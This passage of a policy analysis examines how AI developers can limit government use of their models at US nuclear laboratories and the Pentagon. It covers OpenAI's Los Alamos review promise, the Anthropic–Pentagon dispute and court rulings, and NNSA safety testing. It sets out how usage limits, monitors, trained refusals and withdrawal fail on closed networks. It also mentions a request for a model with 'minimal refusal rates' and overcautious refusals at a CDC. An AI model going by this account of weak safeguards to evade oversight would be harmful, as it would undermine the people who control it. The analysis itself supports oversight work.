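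Designing a new warhead is weapons development, so a company that bans weapons development can allow it only through an exception. The arguments for such an exception are weaker than for the other uses. NNSA can test public models without one. Safety improvements like Lang's could justify changing an explosive in an existing design, but they don't justify Williams's "bespoke" weapons, whose benefit depends entirely on whether they deter rivals or alarm them. The remaining arguments are that the United States already has nuclear weapons and that its government has the authority to build more. These are respectable reasons, and many Americans would find them sufficient.

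But they are reasons to trust a particular government, and the usage policy is written as if no such judgement were involved. OpenAI could make warhead design consistent with its rules by saying that it trusts the US government with this work and explaining which other governments, if any, it would also trust. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying a principle or making an exception for an important customer. If it has never approved warhead design at Los Alamos, it could remove much of the doubt by saying so.

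## Who decides what the models may be used for

Developers have several ways to limit what a government does with their models, but most are weaker on a classified network. For example, if OpenAI told Los Alamos that scientists could use o3 to study ageing plutonium but not to design new warheads, it would struggle to find out whether they complied, because it cannot reach the laboratory's copy of the model.

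### What a company can control

| Means of control | When the company hosts the model | On a closed government network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can check whether the customer complies | The terms still bind the customer, but the company may never learn of a breach |
| Exceptions to the usage policy | The company can end an exception and enforce the change | The company can end an exception only on paper |
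| Refusals trained into the model | The company can adjust them at any time | They work until someone installs or trains a different version |
| Classifiers and monitoring | The company sees the results and can block requests | They work only if someone installs them, and the company may not see the results |
| Staff with security clearances | They can review conversations and advise users | They may be the company's only way to see what users do, if the customer lets them |
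| Withdrawal | The company can cut off access | The company can stop sending new versions, but the old copy keeps running |

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon provides the best evidence of how these limits work in practice. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

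OpenAI has argued that offering its models only through the cloud makes its red lines easier to enforce. Anthropic's experience suggests this depends on who runs the cloud and who can read the logs.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also less restrictive than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its usage terms for a weapons laboratory.

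Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but these refusals are imprecise. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its own partners to fix this. Refusals would be even worse at separating maintenance of an old warhead from design of a new one, because a scientist might ask the same physics question for either purpose.

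Withdrawing from a partnership also gives a developer limited control over models it has already delivered. The Pentagon at first justified its actions against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company had backdoor access to such models. Government lawyers later backed away from this claim, and the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. This should reassure customers, but it also means Anthropic couldn't switch off a delivered model if a customer misused it.

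A developer can still refuse to supply newer models, which gives it leverage because models improve quickly. But the government might not accept a refusal. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

### OpenAI's promise to review uses

When OpenAI announced the Los Alamos agreement in January 2025, it said it would be "careful and selective" in reviewing how the laboratories used its models for nuclear security work. It also said that some of its own researchers, who hold security clearances, would advise on safety. A natural reading is that the cleared researchers review the uses, but it could also mean that they only advise on safety and someone else, perhaps at the laboratory, does the reviewing.

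OpenAI's description of its review as "selective" is ambiguous. OpenAI might choose which uses to allow, or only which ones to review. It also didn't say whether the review happens before the work starts, or whether OpenAI can veto a use.

Reviewing every prompt would be impractical. If 1,000 scientists each sent o3 ten prompts a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, OpenAI would need about 21 full-time reviewers, all cleared to see the secrets involved. Reviewing each project before it begins would be much easier, but it wouldn't catch a scientist who had approval to study ageing plutonium and then asked about a new pit.

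There appears to be no public account of how the review works in practice. OpenAI hasn't said how many people carry out the reviews, which uses they have approved or whether they have ever rejected one. The industry team that Williams described at Los Alamos was closely involved, but engineers who install a model don't necessarily check how people use it. OpenAI also hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the use of its model on Aires Tide.

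During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials said it was unworkable for the military to argue with the company over individual uses, before or after the fact, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI had promised Los Alamos a similar review of uses a year earlier.

The objection is much weaker at a laboratory. A commander can't wait for a company's approval during an operation, but designing a warhead component takes months or years, so a week's review would add little delay. OpenAI's promise is therefore reasonable and could work, but outsiders have no evidence that OpenAI has kept it.

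### What the Pentagon asked of its suppliers

More is known about what the Pentagon wanted from AI developers, because The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract records through a lawsuit. The records cover agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and The Intercept reported that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information.

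The companies were also due to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers of their own future products. The contracts describe the companies as having advanced skill at this, a claim that Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle was dubious. Even if the companies are good at forecasting, they have a conflict of interest when they advise a customer on the risks of products they hope to sell to that customer.

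One document also calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would turn down as few of the Pentagon's requests as possible. OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it.

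There are reasons to doubt that explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But agencies do sometimes release the wrong document, and the lawyer said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

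Whoever is right, the Pentagon evidently asked for a model that refuses few requests, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. On a closed network, a clause like that would weaken the model's refusals, which are the only technical limit certain to come with the model.

None of this is evidence of what NNSA asked for, and the terms on which Los Alamos uses o3 are not public. Williams's remark about specially configured guardrails is better evidence that the laboratories' version refuses less. Asking the Department of Energy for its contracts might settle the matter, if the important parts aren't classified.

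### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth then ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Military Times, *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*, 2026).

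In the dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, nuclear weapons came up mainly in a hypothetical case, and their design was not at issue. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two sides had argued over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile aimed at the United States.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The president's order covered the Department of Energy and therefore NNSA, while the designations concerned the Pentagon and its contractors.

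#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The legal requirement that the Department of Energy stop using Claude therefore lasted only about a month. In April an appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force, and MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could keep working for agencies outside the Pentagon while the cases continued.

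The final rulings also differed. On 27 August the San Francisco judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

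The September ruling doesn't bind NNSA, but it could still affect the laboratories. The law behind it lets executive agencies exclude risky suppliers, so the Department of Energy might be able to do the same. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency as evidence of a security risk. The government didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm.

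A developer may give the government grounds to exclude it if it supplies a model that still refuses some of the government's requests. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* (2026).

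They may be overstating the effect, because the court decided only that the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable in this case. Even before the ruling, agencies could choose a more compliant supplier. But losing one contract is much less serious than being excluded from a department's whole supply chain, so developers now have a stronger reason to remove safeguards their customers dislike.

#### Weapons development

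In November 2026 the dispute moved closer to the laboratories' work when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained to CNBC about Anthropic's terms of service. "You can't use it for weapons development," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

Michael's complaint doesn't fit well with the court record, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop all its limits except those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. He may have meant the company's standard terms, or terms it restored after the talks failed. If Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude to develop weapons, it might have been willing to offer Livermore the same terms. Otherwise, Livermore's designers would need some other exception before using Claude on a warhead.

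### Whether NNSA and Livermore stopped using Claude

No public source appears to show whether NNSA's tests of Claude, its work on the classifier or Livermore's access to Claude stopped, continued or resumed after the president's order. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. FedScoop asked the department about its plans to phase out Claude and got no reply. The department doesn't seem to have announced the result of its review.

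The order alone is weak evidence that anyone lost access, because agencies responded differently. The San Francisco judge ruled in favour of some agencies because they had taken no relevant action, or only interim measures. Others cut Anthropic off and later reversed the decision. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, removed Anthropic from its lists and restored it after the March injunction. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Federal Communications Commission cancelled a trial of Claude on 11 March and started a new one in July for $1.

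Relations with intelligence agencies were also uneven. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which is unrelated to NNSA, had lost access to one of Anthropic's most capable models in June. But The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported in *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* that the White House chief of staff had personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency.

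By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying "we trust Anthropic". Michael contradicted him the next day, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

A reasonable guess is that Livermore either kept Claude or got it back, because the legal duty to stop lasted about a month and other civilian agencies resumed using it. It is harder to guess whether the tests have continued. They depend on a few specialists and a secure computing environment, and NNSA could let them lapse without anyone outside noticing.

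### A tester that is also a customer

The president ordered agencies to stop "all use" of Anthropic's technology. Read literally, the order would have ended the tests in which specialists question Claude about nuclear weapons, since questioning Claude is a way of using it. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and nobody involved is known to have complained about these tests. They were at risk only because Anthropic's tester is part of the same government as the customer in the dispute.

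Anthropic can't replace NNSA as easily as it could an ordinary safety contractor, because the job requires access to Restricted Data. In June 2026, less than four months after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. If the tests had stopped in February and not resumed by then, no government nuclear specialist would have examined either model before its release.

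NNSA is also a customer, through Livermore. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* said wider access to Claude would support research in areas including "nuclear deterrence". Anthropic was therefore openly promoting Claude to a weapons laboratory for work related to its weapons mission, although it didn't describe any specific task. In an announcement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed both the classifier and the Livermore rollout as past projects with the Department of Energy.

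If NNSA's specialists found in testing that Claude was dangerous, Anthropic might delay a model that Livermore wanted, or make it refuse more questions, including Livermore's, which would leave NNSA worse off for having reported the danger. Anthropic might also hesitate to turn down a questionable request from Livermore if it feared losing NNSA, a tester it can't replace.

There is no evidence that either has happened. The official who spoke for the tests worked on counterterrorism, and people in that job have good reason to report a danger. The conflict matters mainly because the results are secret, so readers can't judge whether the tester was too lenient with the company.

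Anthropic also doesn't depend on the government for money. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while its revenue in May 2026 was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to Harris and Cho. The full amount would have been about 0.4 percent of one year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic showed it could afford to refuse a government customer when it turned down the Pentagon's terms. It depends much more on NNSA's knowledge than on government money.

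### The case for the arrangement, and ways to improve it

Despite these problems, the arrangement is much better than having no tests. Anthropic describes its work with NNSA as voluntary cooperation, and without it, probably nobody with access to weapons secrets would have examined Claude in 2024. Having the same agency as a customer may even help, because scientists who use a model every day can notice abilities that a short test would miss. This only helps if the users can tell the testers what they find.

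The simplest improvement would be to keep safety tests out of disputes over purchasing. When the government orders agencies to stop using a company's products, it could make an exception for testing them. Distrust of the company that built a model is a poor reason to stop checking the model for nuclear risks. A president could ignore a convention of exempting tests, so Congress might need to put the exemption into law.

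A second tester would also help. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. If the institute had staff with access to Restricted Data, it could keep testing models for nuclear risks when NNSA couldn't. But the institute is also a federal body, so an order to every agency would stop both from testing.

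British specialists would not be under the US president's authority and could draw on their country's experience with its own nuclear weapons. They would still need permission to handle the relevant secrets, and might be able to tell an American company even less than NNSA does.

The National Security Agency's contract may be a useful precedent for limiting how the laboratories use AI models. It reportedly omits the "any lawful use" clause and bars Claude from processing Americans' data. The Decoder reported that the White House wants to use it as a template for other companies. A laboratory's contract could similarly exclude work on new types of warhead. This would give OpenAI or Anthropic a clear limit to cite, without requiring the laboratory to ask permission for each use.

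Someone would still have to check that the laboratory complied. Auditors with security clearances who work for neither the laboratory nor the developer could read a sample of the logs and publish only how many uses they examined and how many broke the terms. They would sometimes struggle to tell whether a question about plutonium concerned an old warhead or a new one, but unlike a developer with no access to the network, they could ask the scientist.
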